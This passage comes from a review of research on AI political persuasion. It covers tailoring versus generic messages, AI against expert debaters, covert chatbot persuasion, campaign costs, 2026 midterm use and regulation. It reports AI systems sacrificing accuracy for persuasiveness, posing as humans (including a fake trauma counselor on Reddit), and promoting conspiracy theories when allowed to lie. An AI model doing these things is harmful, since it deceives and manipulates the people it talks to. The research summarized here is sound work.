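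The number of checkable claims a model made seems to explain much of why some models were more persuasive than others. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density, the researchers' term for the number of claims, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested. They did not vary information density directly, so its apparent effect may partly reflect other qualities of a good argument.

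The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccurate claims do not seem to be why the models were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

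### Donations, actions and repeated contact

In 2026, Caffier and colleagues tested tailoring with real money. They ran two experiments, one with 658 Americans and one with 642. Participants saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. The tailored posts addressed readers of a certain age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity.

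In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts reduced donations. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain was significant but came to about a quarter of a cent per post.

Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both experiments, so better AI tailoring cannot explain why the second came out differently. They replaced only the human posts, this time asking ordinary people to write for someone like themselves. That change may explain the difference, or it may be due to chance. The donation figures combine human and AI posts, and readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. They rated its falsely tailored posts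 significantly lower, as readers had in the first experiment. For AI-written appeals, the evidence that false tailoring does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that accurate tailoring helps.

Changing what people do, such as whether they donate, may require different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting them to sign a petition. The small benefit of personalization in the *Science* study could therefore be larger or smaller for political action.

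Single messages and conversations also don't show what happens as an AI learns more about someone over time. Teeny, in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, lists repetition among the features of delivery that researchers should consider. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who talked with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the models had summaries of the earlier conversations, and others had a profile from a long survey that included psychological scales. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people depended more on repeated contact than on personalization. The study was about advice, not political persuasion, but it gives little reason to assume that a more detailed profile quickly gives an AI strong influence over its user.

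### Which differences between studies matter most?

Teeny and Matz's 2026 review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, proposes classifying studies by their data sources and other design choices. The table classifies the main experiments this way.

| Study | Personal data | Outcome | Tailored compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Ratings, stated willingness to pay | Better for a trip, no significant difference for sneakers |
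| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Perceived persuasiveness | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Facts drawn from a set of ten demographic and political attributes | Attitudes after a message | No significant difference overall |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party, ideology | Attitude change after a message | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Attitudes after a debate | Higher odds, not significant |
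| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Attitudes after a conversation | 0.43 points better |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Small donations | Better in one experiment of two |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compare and which outcomes they measure. Tailoring looks most effective when they compare matching with mismatching messages, or a tailored AI with an untailored human, and when they ask people what they find persuasive. The findings are compatible when researchers compare tailored with generic AI messages and measure political attitudes. A true gain of about half a point would fit within Hackenburg and Margetts' confidence interval and would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect. By a rough calculation, Hackenburg and Margetts would have needed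 more than 50 times as many participants to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points with their design.

Live conversation and newer models can both make an AI considerably more persuasive, but when the *Science* study combined them, personal data still added less than a point. Whether the type of data matters is unknown, because no large experiment has given the same model some people's demographics and other people's personality traits and then measured their political attitudes.

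The subject of the message may also matter. Matz and colleagues suggest that an ad for a weekend in Rome can be personalized more meaningfully than one for sneakers, because it can highlight different activities for different people. One traveler may want museums and another nightlife, but the best argument for a policy may be much the same for both.

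## What does the finding mean for manipulation and elections?

If one good argument works on most people, an AI can persuade them without knowing who they are. After Cambridge Analytica, people feared secret messages written for each voter's weaknesses. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 raised support by about 6 points with untailored messages, so the finding shifts the worry about AI in politics more than it removes it. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Margetts criticized the "grand claims" of technology leaders and added that the research "highlights the persuasiveness of GPT's 'best message'" without targeting.

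Whether generic persuasion counts as manipulation depends on how the AI persuades. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI can easily manipulate people without any personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate in *Science* that about 30% of the claims made by a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would be inaccurate.

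### AI against expert persuaders

Generic persuasion has improved a good deal since GPT-4. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 text conversations in which AI models or people tried to persuade someone. In the first of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the models to persuade by supplying information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

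The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online did, and 5.6 points more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. They had chosen the issues themselves, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, so the AI's effect was more than 50% larger.

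In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. But its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6) when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, about 50 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 almost at once.

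Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in a short time. The advantage may be smaller in speech, since a canvasser can talk much faster than a debater can type. But the amount of information is probably not the whole explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling models to rely on information didn't make them more persuasive overall and made OpenAI's models less persuasive. The study's chatbots still did better than real campaign material. One issue was whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. Conversations raised support by 20 points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

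AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026, conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But these actions required little effort or money. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) points out that the donations were fractions of a pound and may not be a good guide to larger gifts.

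### People have to listen first

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments, whereas a campaign has to get a voter's attention before it can change the voter's mind. Simon thinks getting attention is difficult and changing an existing view is harder still. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) similarly argue in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies require participants to be exposed to the message, so they don't examine whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to contact them through an AI at all.

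*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people that comes closer to ordinary use. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

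Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a two-option version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

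This is the best available evidence against the fear of hidden manipulation, but it covers only one policy. The chatbot argued only when the topic came up, so the effect may be small because people rarely discussed it rather than because they resisted the arguments. A chatbot could have more opportunities to persuade people on subjects they often raise themselves, such as whom to vote for. A one-point shift would also matter more if it came from the developer of a very popular chatbot than from a single campaign.

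Linch describes a case where covert persuasion apparently worked. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts powered by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. Some used false identities, including one that posed as a trauma counselor. But people go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so these readers were already willing to listen.

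### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of getting people's attention. They first found that a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a human advocate. Both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained a month later. They then bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and compared the costs with those of video ads on YouTube.

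| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. A "persuaded voter" here is one more supporter of the policy, who may or may not vote differently.

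The chatbots look cheaper mainly because of what Chen and colleagues assumed about real-world effects. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in the experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbots would keep their full effect. With the median answer, a video ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and even the cheapest chatbot would have to be nearly seven times as persuasive to match that cost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated what chatbots can do outside a survey.

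Chatbots are also hard to scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 130 million American adults saw this ad, the chatbot would persuade about 57,000 voters.

### Close races and the choice of whom to contact

Simchon and colleagues' argument that small effects add up is strongest in close elections. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency. If opinions turned into votes one for one, the 0.43 points that personal data added in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues would add 430 votes for every 100,000 people who had a conversation. In practice the number would be lower, because 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. The argument is sound, but it applies even more strongly to generic persuasion, whose effect was about twenty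 times as large.

Personal data can also help a campaign that uses a single message. In the first railway example, tailoring did not help, but the jobs message still worked better on younger voters than on older ones. A campaign that can afford to reach only half the electorate would therefore gain 6 points per person reached by sending that message to younger voters, compared with 5 by choosing people at random.

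Hackenburg and Margetts did not test this use of data, because their application assigned participants to conditions at random. Their result therefore does not show that voter databases are useless to campaigns, or that AI cannot make them more useful.

Targeting the right people may matter most for turnout. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased action mainly among those who already did. A campaign that wants signatures or votes therefore benefits from knowing who its supporters are. Michael Tesler, a political scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), expects that any improvement AI brings to microtargeting would be "a real benefit" for getting people to vote.

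### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Judging by the spending researchers could count, campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI mostly to make ads. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI. By the end of the midterms, campaigns had spent $187 million promoting such ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. These totals show how widely campaigns used AI to make ads, but not whether anyone tailored the ads or whether they worked.

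Some campaigns also tried live conversation, which researchers have found to be the most effective kind of persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used them to reach more people than his staff could. A chatbot could be useful to a campaign even if it persuades nobody, because campaigns also use the information it collects to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

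Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the people it texted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign would have to text almost 6 million people to start the 100,000 conversations in the Florida calculation.

Tadepalli also argues that effective AI persuasion would have shown up in the election results. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election, Republicans might have done worse without the ads, and polls would already have captured any effect from early in the campaign. The low reply rate is more informative because it directly measures whether people reply, a step that survey experiments leave out.

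Linch weighs the experiments against the apparent lack of real-world effects and puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined. This estimate rests more on judgment than on measurement, and it is considerably lower than the debating results alone would suggest.

### Do rules on personal data reach the risk?

The European Union has the most direct limits on political microtargeting. Since October 2025, its regulation on political advertising has let advertisers use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion and ethnicity. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

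These rules would have stopped an advertiser from using several of the attributes that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4, including party and religion. They would have required only a label on the generic messages, which were at least as persuasive as the targeted ones. The rules also restrict the use of data to choose who sees an ad, where the data may be more valuable, and they protect privacy whether or not targeting works. But they were not designed for an AI that persuades people without using data about them.

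The United States does not regulate AI in politics at the federal level (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to a report described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Requiring labels would probably not make the messages less persuasive. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, messages shifted opinion by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*). Chen and colleagues likewise found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or claimed to be human. Labels might still help people decide whether to start a conversation, but neither experiment tested this.

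A warning may protect people against AI persuasion better than a label does. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a short general warning before an AI tried to change their views, and concludes that such warnings offer some protection.

AI developers can act on generic persuasion directly, but OpenAI has made it less central to its safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, originally tracked persuasion, and OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticize that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's arguments were. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks and said it would instead rely on measures such as banning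 the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. The ban applies whether or not a campaign uses personal data, so it covers generic messages too, but a campaign can use another company's model.

Developers could also require models to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. An accuracy requirement restricts deception of any listener while still allowing honest argument. But it depends on the developer building it into the model, because a propagandist who writes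 the instructions can leave it out.
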